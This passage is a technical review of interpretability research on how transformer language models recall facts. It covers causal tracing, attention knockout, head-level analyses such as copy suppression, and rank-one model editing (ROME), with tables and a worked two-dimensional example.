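The two methods also disagreed about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where Zhang and Nanda could compare their results with earlier work. They corrupted the second mention of the subject (S2), either with noise or by replacing it with the recipient's name, and restored one head at a time over 500 prompts. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads of each class they detected when measuring the effect by probability.

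| Corruption of S2 | Name Movers | Duplicate Token | S-Inhibition | Negative Name Movers | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Neither method found the whole circuit, which supports the original study's use of path patching. The choice of which token to corrupt also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first two names instead of S2, almost every version of the method found all three Name Movers.

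Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model as well as hiding information. Adding a large random vector to a token embedding produces an input unlike any in training, so the model's components may respond in ways they never would to real text. The Name Movers offer some evidence. On clean prompts, they put 0.58 of their attention on the recipient's name. After a swap, they attended to the other name instead, which is correct for the new sentence. With noise, they split their attention between the recipient (0.26) and the subject (0.21).

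The damage from noise was also harder to repair. Restoring the values of the S-Inhibition heads gave a recovery score of 1.04 for swapped prompts but only 0.49 for noised prompts, where 1 means the logit difference fully recovered. Head 0.10, which normally detects the repeated name, appeared to harm performance under noise. It is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention from S2 to S1 largely disappeared.

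This is tentative evidence about attention heads in a small model. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL is an illusion. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave a sharper MLP peak than noise did.

We might expect a lower peak under swapping even if middle MLPs do recall facts, which would explain part of the gap. The Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower are both landmarks in European capitals. Swapping one for the other leaves that shared information in place, so restoring clean states can only show where the model distinguishes between them. The swapped prompt also has its own answer, so while five restored MLPs push the output towards "Paris", dozens of others still push it towards "Rome". Noise doesn't introduce a competing answer. Still, the height of the peak depends heavily on the type of corruption, so the 6.6 points for MLPs don't measure how much of a fact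 those layers store.

### Probability, logits and windows of layers

The claim about the subject's *last* token depends on the measure. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLPs over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 when measured by probability but 1.22 when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, and the 0.77 means that the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last one.

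Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, partly because probability can fail to reveal components that work against the right answer. A probability can't fall below zero. In the indirect-object runs with a swapped name, the recipient's name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. Negative Name Mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was within two standard deviations of the average effect, so it went undetected. The head was easy to detect with logit difference, which has no lower limit.

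Later studies haven't settled on one procedure. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies models that route each token through a few of many MLPs. It keeps the original noise level but scores results by logit difference. It also chooses the important layers using one set of facts and tests them on another, which reduces the risk of picking a layer that stood out by chance.

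Restoring several layers together exaggerates the peak as well. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLPs together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers in GPT-2 XL, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed peak. Restoring single MLPs produced only a weak peak, at layer 15. The layers in a window may jointly compute something that none of them can compute alone, or restoring the window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between its layers.

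A window can even produce a peak that suggests the wrong explanation. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words and can read text in both directions. They replaced the subject with the mask symbols the model was trained on, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs that noise creates. With windows of ten layers, they found two peaks dominated by MLPs, in layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. With one layer at a time, only layer 0's attention stood out, with an effect of about 0.23 on a scale where 1 is full recovery, while no single MLP exceeded about 0.03.

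Guo and colleagues concluded that the second peak was an artefact, a sum of many small and redundant contributions. But the MLPs in the first peak were individually just as weak, and the evidence for that peak comes from restoring them jointly. MLPs 1 to 8 together recovered 0.78 of the answer, and 0.94 with the attention of layer 0 added. LLaDA isn't a GPT-style model, so these layers don't correspond to anything in GPT-2 XL. Still, the comparison suggests testing single layers and whole blocks before using any windowed trace to identify a site.

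### Grammar instead of facts

If the two sites belong to a process specific to recalling facts, tracing other kinds of prediction might give different results. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, traced GPT-2 XL on grammatical agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". They found no clear division between an early MLP site and a late attention site.

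Niu and colleagues report that many factual traces lack the division too, and they reject the idea that it separates facts from grammar. Without those traces, the grammar result would fit the hypothesis, which is about facts, and would even suggest that recalling a fact differs from following a rule of grammar. Niu and colleagues think MLPs store patterns of which tokens tend to go together, and that calling these patterns knowledge overstates what the model has.

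The objection is strongest against treating the average trace as a description of how the model recalls each fact. An average over 1,000 prompts can have two clear peaks even if many single prompts have only one or none, as the exceptions that Meng and colleagues reported already suggested. The objection is weaker evidence that facts and grammar share a mechanism, because two traces can lack a clear pattern for different reasons. In some agreement tasks, for instance, the word that determines the answer comes right before the answer, so an early and a late site would fall on the same token.

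### Seventeen models

The original study traced only GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) traced 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly completed facts. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model, so they aren't a separate architecture.

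In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLPs at the subject's last token had the largest effects. In the Qwen models, early attention layers had strong effects. The DeepSeek models generally behaved like the models they were built from, so those based on Qwen showed the attention effect and the one based on LLaMA did not. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen-based models rely more on early attention than on MLPs to recall facts.

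The families are less uniform than this summary suggests. GPT-2 Large also showed a marked early attention effect. Across the Qwen family, the paper describes early attention and MLPs as contributing jointly, a weaker claim than its main conclusion.

They looked for a design feature that would explain why the models' traces differ, but found none. LLaMA and Qwen both let groups of attention heads share keys and values, yet their traces differ. The differences don't correspond to MLP size, number of heads or vocabulary size either. Meng and colleagues had suggested that models with fewer layers might have to concentrate early attention in a layer or two, but GPT-2 Small and Medium have few layers and show no clear attention effect at that token.

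### Why severing and knockout disagreed

Choe and colleagues then severed the layers where the restoration effects were most concentrated. They restored the clean state but put back the chosen component's corrupted output, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Effect lost, attention severed | Effect lost, MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
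| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, MLPs dominate in all four models, and attention matters least in the two where restoration had made it look most important. Choe and colleagues got different results again in a third experiment, where they set the outputs of attention or MLPs to zero at the subject's last token in five consecutive layers. Zeroing early MLPs did substantial damage in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while in the two Qwen-based models zeroing early attention did substantial damage too.

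They argue that this happens because information can get around a severed attention layer through other attention paths, whereas an MLP works on one position and has no alternative path. They consider knockout the more reliable test of attention.

The design of the severing test suggests a simpler reason. The test restores only one position and leaves the other tokens of the subject's name corrupted. An attention layer at the restored position that gathers information from the rest of the name therefore gathers corrupted information. Replacing its output with the corrupted version changes little, even if the layer is essential in a normal run. An MLP reads only the restored position, so its input is clean and replacing its output can change more. This biases the test against finding a role for attention, and weakens the original study's comparison, in which severing attention in GPT-2 XL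 seemed to make no difference.

Knockout is a form of zero ablation, which Li and Janson found can itself do damage. It also changes the measure. Choe and colleagues counted how many of the model's 50 highest-ranked tokens resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. A drop in that count means that the model has lost vocabulary related to the subject, which is a broader failure than failing to recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

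Even the knockout results didn't fully follow model family. Blocking early attention caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B, as it did in the Qwen models, and the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were inconsistent.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) later found a smaller difference between the families. It applied the standard method, with noise and windows of ten layers, to LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main early site was in the MLPs in both models, though Qwen also had a secondary early attention effect. Park and Jo used different facts and instruction-tuned versions of the models, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together they give stronger evidence that early attention contributes in Qwen than that it contributes more than the MLPs.

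Park and Jo also checked whether the site moves with the model's confidence. They divided the facts into thirds by the probability of the correct word in the clean run. In all four models they traced, including two that fill in masked words, the peak stayed in the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token. In LLaMA-3-8B, for example, restoration recovered 86 per cent of the lost probability for the most confident third and 73 per cent for the least confident, and the other models showed a difference in the same direction. The location of the peak is therefore more reliable than its size for comparing models that recall different facts.

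### Subjects at the first position

Another possible confound is the attention sink. Many factual prompts begin with the subject, as in "LeBron James plays the sport of", so adding noise to the subject also corrupts the first token, which most heads attend to by default.

In GPT-2, the sink depends on the position rather than the word. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the sink hardly changed when they erased only the first token's own embedding, but shrank sharply when they removed its position embedding instead. Causal tracing adds noise to the sum of the token and position embeddings, so it could disturb the sink as well as hide the subject. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations in Qwen2.5-7B, extreme values that often occur at the same tokens as sinks, to the MLPs of two early layers, the fourth and fifth. Restoring a clean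 state in the early layers might therefore repair the sink, and the answer could recover for reasons that have little to do with the fact.

Choe and colleagues report no control for subjects at the first position. They repeated the tracing with 100 single-token subjects to check whether Qwen's early attention was only assembling long names, and the difference between the families remained. But the sink matters most for single-token subjects, because when one opens the prompt, its last token is also the first token of the prompt. Attention heads at that position can attend only to that same token, so an attention effect there can't come from gathering information elsewhere in the prompt.

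One could measure how much of the early effect comes from the attention sink by putting the same neutral words before every subject, so that no subject is in the first position, and comparing the traces with and without those words.

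## How attention heads carry a fact to the end of the prompt

Causal tracing points to the subject's last token, but the model predicts the next word at the end of the prompt, so attention heads must carry information from one position to the other. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, investigated when this happens and what the heads carry. They studied GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word is "Apple".

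### Attention knockout

Their method, attention knockout, extends the causal mask. To block attention from one position to another in a given layer, they set the attention score between the two to minus infinity in every head of that layer before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero.

The remaining weights must still add up to one, so they grow. The table shows this for an invented head at the last position of a prompt.

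| Blocked token | Weight on first token | Weight on subject's last token | Weight on prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Subject's last token | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| First token | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A knockout in one layer may have little effect, because the model can move the same information in the next layer. Geva and colleagues therefore applied the knockout to nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They measured the fall in the answer's probability as a percentage of its normal value, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 counts as 60 per cent.

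Blocking the last position from attending to the subject lowered the prediction's probability by up to 60 per cent, with the largest falls in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest falls in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject, even when the subject comes first in the prompt. Within the subject's name, the last token mattered most. When it was the only subject token left unblocked, the model usually still made the same prediction.

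These figures are harder to interpret when a prompt opens with its subject, because blocking the subject then also blocks the first token. Blocking the first token does substantial damage whatever word is there, which fits its role as an attention sink. As the table's last row shows, a head that attended mostly to the first token writes much more from the other tokens once it is blocked. When the first token was always left visible, the largest fall from blocking the subject was 40 per cent instead of 60. The subject clearly still matters, and 40 per cent may be too low, since a one-token subject at the start of a prompt stays visible in this version.

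*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also uses attention knockout and adds controls that block other kinds of connection in the same layers. Such controls help distinguish the effect of losing particular information from the general damage caused by a knockout at that depth.

### From subject to answer in three steps

Geva and colleagues describe recall as three steps. For "Beats Music is owned by", they would be:

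1. In the early and middle layers, MLPs add information about the company to the residual stream at "Music", the subject's last token.
2. Attention heads bring information about the relation, being owned by someone, to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, heads at the last position read from "Music" and write "Apple".

To check the first step, Geva and colleagues converted the stream at each position into logits and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Choe and colleagues later adapted this test. At the subject's last token, the share rose to nearly 50 per cent, far higher than at other positions. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For "Sukarno", they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so the measure picks up loosely related words as well as facts.

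Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the subject's last token cut this share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30 per cent. This difference agrees with the causal-tracing results, even allowing for the damage that zero ablation does.

For the third step, they looked at what each attention layer wrote at the last position. They counted an extraction whenever the token a layer raised most was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer made an extraction for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLPs. Blocking the last position from reading the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2 per cent, and blocking it from reading the rest of the prompt reduced it to 31.5 per cent. When the last position could read only the first token, there were no extractions, so the first token doesn't supply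 answers, even though blocking it does damage.

The heads also extract the answer rather than just forwarding it. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average among all tokens in the subject's vector, but first in the attention layer's output. Extraction also depends on the first step, since it fell by up to half when Geva and colleagues fed the upper attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers.

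The heads themselves may store some of the facts. For 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 XL, a head's output-value matrix linked one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, accepts that heads can recall facts this way, but notes that they have roughly half as many parameters as the MLPs, and that only some of these are in the value and output matrices. Most stored facts could still be in the MLPs.

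### Retests of the three steps

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applied the same test to GPT-2 and to two versions of Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. In all of them, the answer's probability fell notably when the last position could no longer get information from the subject in the later middle layers. So the late transfer of information about the subject isn't unique to GPT-2's design.

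A strong flow of information from the subject can accompany a false answer as well as a true one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the length of the vector that attention carries from the subject to the last position in LLaMA-3-8B. In the middle layers, the vector was long both for correct facts and for false answers that draw on associations with the subject.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, took a closer look at the first step in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They wanted to know which layers must process the subject before the model can answer. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", their method works as follows:

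1. Freeze the subject's vectors after some layer and copy them into every later layer. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks where the subject needs no more processing.
2. Skip as many earlier layers as possible by feeding the output of one layer straight into a later one. Fill the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English.
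3. Keep only the layers without which the model stops answering "German".

For most facts, the model had to process the subject through several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that worked, usually a larger set deeper in the model. Feeding one layer's output into a much later layer creates an unusual input, so these alternatives show what the model can do rather than what it normally does. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model looks up the whole fact in one layer.

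### Weak contributions that add up

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found a less selective process in trained models, mainly Pythia-2.8b, than the third step suggests. That step suggests that heads use the relation to pick out the one property the prompt asks for, which is possible in principle. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a theoretical model with one head per relation, where each head reads from the subject only if the prompt contains its relation.

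They split each head's contribution to the logits by the token it came from. On 106 prompts covering ten relations, they found four sources of the right answer:

- Subject heads get their contribution almost entirely from the subject. They raise properties of Michael Jordan such as "basketball", even if the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads get theirs almost entirely from the relation. They raise many sports when the prompt asks for a sport, with little regard to who the athlete is.
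- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last position raise many answers of the right type, much as relation heads do.

The four sources supplied 18, 24, 27 and 30 per cent of the right answer's logit, measured relative to the average logit. Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that lower the answer's logit, so these figures cover only positive contributions.

The table shows the contributions of one mixed head, head 22.15, to three logits after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

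| Next token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | less than 0.327 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

The totals include tiny contributions from other tokens. The relation alone would favour "games", and "basketball" comes out ahead only after the subject's contribution is added, by just 0.07. Head 17.30 ranks "basketball" only 35th on the same prompt but still adds 0.78 to its logit. Many such contributions can add up to a confident answer because "basketball" is both a sport and a property of Jordan, while its rivals are usually only one or the other.

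Chughtai and colleagues compare this to recognising multiples of six without memorising them. A number gets 1 point if it is even and 1 point if it is a multiple of three, then loses 1.5 points. Six scores 0.5 and four scores −0.5. Only multiples of six score above zero, although neither rule could identify them alone.

Geva and colleagues' results are consistent with this account. Their extraction test used the output of a whole attention layer, which sums all its heads, so the layer could favour "basketball" even if few of its heads did. Some subject heads attend more to the subject when the relation matches, as the three-step account suggests, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a few cases.

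The boundary between subject and relation was also less clear in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. Its head 26.6 favoured the right sport for each athlete while attending only to the relation tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from those tokens to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport. An earlier head had apparently copied information about the athlete to the word "sport". Facts can therefore reach the end of a prompt indirectly, and knockouts applied only at the last position will miss part of that route.

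The additive account also reveals a gap in the indirect-object circuit. To continue "John gave a drink to", a model must predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Wang and colleagues' circuit explains only how the model predicts which name. Chughtai and colleagues found the three kinds of head in GPT-2 XL too, but they tested that model only briefly.

### A memorised fact against a false one

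Researchers can also identify what heads do by putting a false statement in the prompt, so that copying the statement and recalling the fact lead to different answers. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts.

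Models gave the memorised capital more often when they were larger and when the country appeared often in training data. Yu and colleagues then looked for heads whose direct contribution favoured one answer. In GPT-2 XL, they chose head 35.19 as a memory head and 25.20 as a context head. In their most successful experiment, they multiplied the value vectors of memory head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b by −0.7. This raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 26 to 86 per cent and reduced the share of memorised answers from 43 to 4 per cent.

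A negative multiplier makes the head suppress the answers it normally supports, rather than just switching it off, so the experiment doesn't show that the head was responsible for all the memorised answers. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43 to 50 per cent. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) also finds that copying is easier to induce than recall.

Head 15.7 wasn't a general memory head either. Its weights mainly promote geographical words. When Yu and colleagues used the same multiplier on facts from many subjects, the model gave fewer answers of both kinds. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues (2025) found that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The term "memory head" is therefore better understood as describing what a head does on one set of prompts.

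### The same heads in both tasks

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on GPT-2 small. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the false answer above the true one on 96 per cent of 10,000 prompts.

The heads that most strongly favoured the false answer, "Google", included the three Name Movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The two Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10, favoured the true answer most strongly. They accounted for 33 and 37 per cent, respectively, of all the head contributions that favoured the true answer over the false one.

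Instead of supplying "Apple", heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Google" and lower its logit. This is the copy suppression already known from the indirect-object task, where it lowers the logit of the right name. It helps here because "Google" is a false answer.

Ortu and colleagues confirmed that the two heads matter by changing them. Ablating both reduced the share of prompts on which the true answer scored higher than the false one from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised that share from 4 to about 50 per cent. The multiplication comes after the softmax, so unlike a knockout, it leaves the other weights unchanged. A weight of 0.3 would become 1.5, though the head normally cannot produce a weight above 1.

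This reuse is good evidence that the five heads' functions aren't specific to names or to sentences about giving, but we can learn much less from it about how GPT-2 recalls facts. Both tasks put a word in the prompt that the model is likely to repeat, so it makes sense that heads that copy or suppress copying are active in both. But the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" has no earlier "Seattle" for them to copy or suppress.

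The overlap is also only partial. Heads 7.2 and 7.10 contributed most of layer 7's support for the false answer, but neither belongs to the indirect-object circuit. Ortu and colleagues mainly measured what heads write directly to the logits, so their results don't show whether the S-Inhibition heads or the heads that detect repetition play a similar role here.

### Other prompts and larger models

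Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the main findings about heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9b. They also found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was right on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts when the false statement was left out, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model could recall correctly. With a corrected set of 6,098 prompts, strengthening the two heads raised the share of true answers from 5 to 46 per cent.

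More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and nearly all of those asked which company makes a product. Many of the product names contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". The model can complete such a prompt by copying "Microsoft" without recalling anything. After the researchers strengthened heads 10.7 and 11.10, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three categories of prompt, including vehicles and electronics.

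This could also affect the three-step account, because Geva and colleagues drew their prompts from the same collection of facts, CounterFact. Some of their extractions may be copies of a word in the subject's name. Chughtai and colleagues avoided prompts that allow such copying, so the problem is less likely to affect the additive account.

Changing the prompt's wording made as much difference as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", true answers rose to 49.8 per cent without any change to the model. Strengthening the two heads as well raised this to 94 per cent, but that figure covers only prompts where the model gave the true or the false answer. It gave neither on about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, so true answers made up about 64 per cent of the total.

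In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of heads with similar control. Switching off the head that most favoured the false answer, or strengthening two that favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Control may be spread over more heads, or a head's direct contribution to the logits may not reliably indicate its importance in this model.

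*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied conflicts between facts that a model has learned, with no false statement in the prompt. The effect of intervening on heads rose steeply as more heads were included, then levelled off after about 2 per cent of heads in Qwen3-4B and 5 per cent in GPT-2 XL. That 5 per cent is about 60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, far more than the one or two in the earlier experiments.

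The conflict may also begin before late heads such as 9.6 and 10.7 act at the end of the prompt. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, reports that early attention to the context suppresses the MLPs that would add memorised facts at the subject. This happens much less for subjects shown in images than for subjects named in text. If GPT-2 works similarly, a false statement could already weaken the true answer at the subject.

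## Editing weights to test where facts are stored

To test their hypothesis that middle-layer MLPs store facts, Meng and colleagues rewrote the weights of a single MLP in GPT-2 XL, using a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). If these MLPs store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the right change to one of them should make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, however the question is worded. The model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

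### The MLP as a key-value memory

ROME changes only $W$, the second of an MLP's two matrices. It treats the input to $W$ as a key $k$ that identifies the subject, and the output as a value $v$ that encodes properties of that subject. (These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention heads.) On this view, $W$ stores facts by satisfying $Wk \approx v$ for many key-value pairs at once.

An edit has to add a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ while disturbing the old ones as little as possible. With the old keys as the columns of $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$, the new matrix $\hat W$ should

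$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The solution takes four steps:

1. Assume that the original $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as possible. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives $WKK^\top = VK^\top$.
2. Add the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, which means finding where the derivative of $\tfrac12\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat W k_* - v_*)$ is zero. This gives $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$.
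3. Subtract the first equation from the second and write $C$ for $KK^\top$, which leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$.
4. Multiply by $C^{-1}$ on the right, then choose $\Lambda$ so that $\hat W k_*$ equals $v_*$.

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The change is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. An edit therefore shifts the outputs for all subjects along the same line, and the shift is largest for subjects whose keys resemble $k_*$.

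The first step assumes that $W$ solves this least-squares problem, although training only adjusted $W$ to predict text. The stored keys are also unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys that the model produced when run on Wikipedia articles.

### Choosing the key and the value

The key for a subject depends partly on the words before it. To get a key that works in many contexts, Meng and colleagues put 20 short texts, generated by the model, in front of the subject's name and averaged the keys at the subject's last token. Leaving out these prefixes lowered ROME's overall score on their main test from 89.2 to 86.1.

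To find the value, they kept the weights fixed and searched for a vector that would make the model answer "Paris" when it replaced the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalised changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model would still describe the Space Needle as a tower. They made the edit at layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect in their causal traces.

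The search looks for any vector that produces "Paris", whether or not the model normally represents cities that way. A successful edit therefore shows that an MLP's output at the subject can control the answer, but not that the old answer came from that MLP.

### An edit in two dimensions

In this invented example, keys and values have two numbers each. The first number in a value favours "Seattle" and the second favours "Paris". Suppose that

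$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle's key is $k_*$, and its current value is $Wk_* = (2, 0)$, which favours "Seattle". The matrix $C$ indicates that stored keys are usually larger in their first coordinate than in their second. We get $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. The value has to change by $(-2, 2)$, so $\Lambda = (-1.6, 1.6)$ and

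$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.4 & -1.6\\ 0.4 & 1.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.6\\ 0.4 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares this edit with one that ignores $C$ by treating it as the identity matrix.

| Subject | Key | Value before | After the edit | After an edit that ignores $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
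| Pike Place Market | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0, 1) |

Both edits change the Space Needle's location to Paris, but only the one that uses $C$ keeps the market's location as Seattle, because it puts most of the change in the second coordinate, which the stored keys use less.

### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 records from zsRE, a set of factual questions. GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer to 22.2 per cent of the questions before editing and 99.8 per cent after. ROME also did well on rephrased questions, though not as well as two editing networks trained on zsRE data. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 24.2 per cent both before and after, but this is a weak test for damage, because a randomly chosen fact is rarely close to the edited one.

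"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert, with rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two score columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last shows how often it still gave the correct answer a higher probability for similar subjects, such as the Louvre after an edit to the Eiffel Tower. MEND is a network trained to turn gradients into weight changes.

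| Editor | Original wording (%) | Rephrased (%) | Neighbours unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with small changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The other editors either failed to generalise to new wordings or changed too many facts about related subjects, and ROME mostly avoided both problems. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine. The edit did not change the model's description of the physicist Robert Millikan, whom it wrongly called an astronomer both before and after.

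Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact, but found it somewhat less fluent. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing the model's output for prompts about the Space Needle doesn't change its output for prompts about Seattle's iconic landmark.

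### Moving the edit to other layers and tokens

Meng and colleagues then repeated the edit at different layers and token positions. Edits at the subject's last token worked best, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to the peak in the causal traces. The researchers took this agreement as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

Meng and colleagues also tried editing attention by fine-tuning the query, key and value weights of all heads in layer 33. When they used this method and ROME to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, both edited models completed the original prompt with "Rome". Given the prompt "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the model with edited attention generated text describing it as a symbol of France, while the ROME model generated text describing it as the symbol of Rome. They concluded that changing late attention teaches the model a phrase,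 while changing a middle MLP changes the stored fact.

The comparison changes the editing method as well as the location, so it doesn't isolate the effect of location. Constrained fine-tuning generalised to only 48.7 per cent of rephrased prompts even when applied to an MLP, so the attention edit may have been weak partly because it used fine-tuning.

### Tracing scores barely predict edit success

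In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out that Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase's team asked whether the trace of a single fact predicts where to edit that fact. They used ROME to edit each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured edit success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. For the tracing score, they used the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring five neighbouring MLPs.

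At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and that adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

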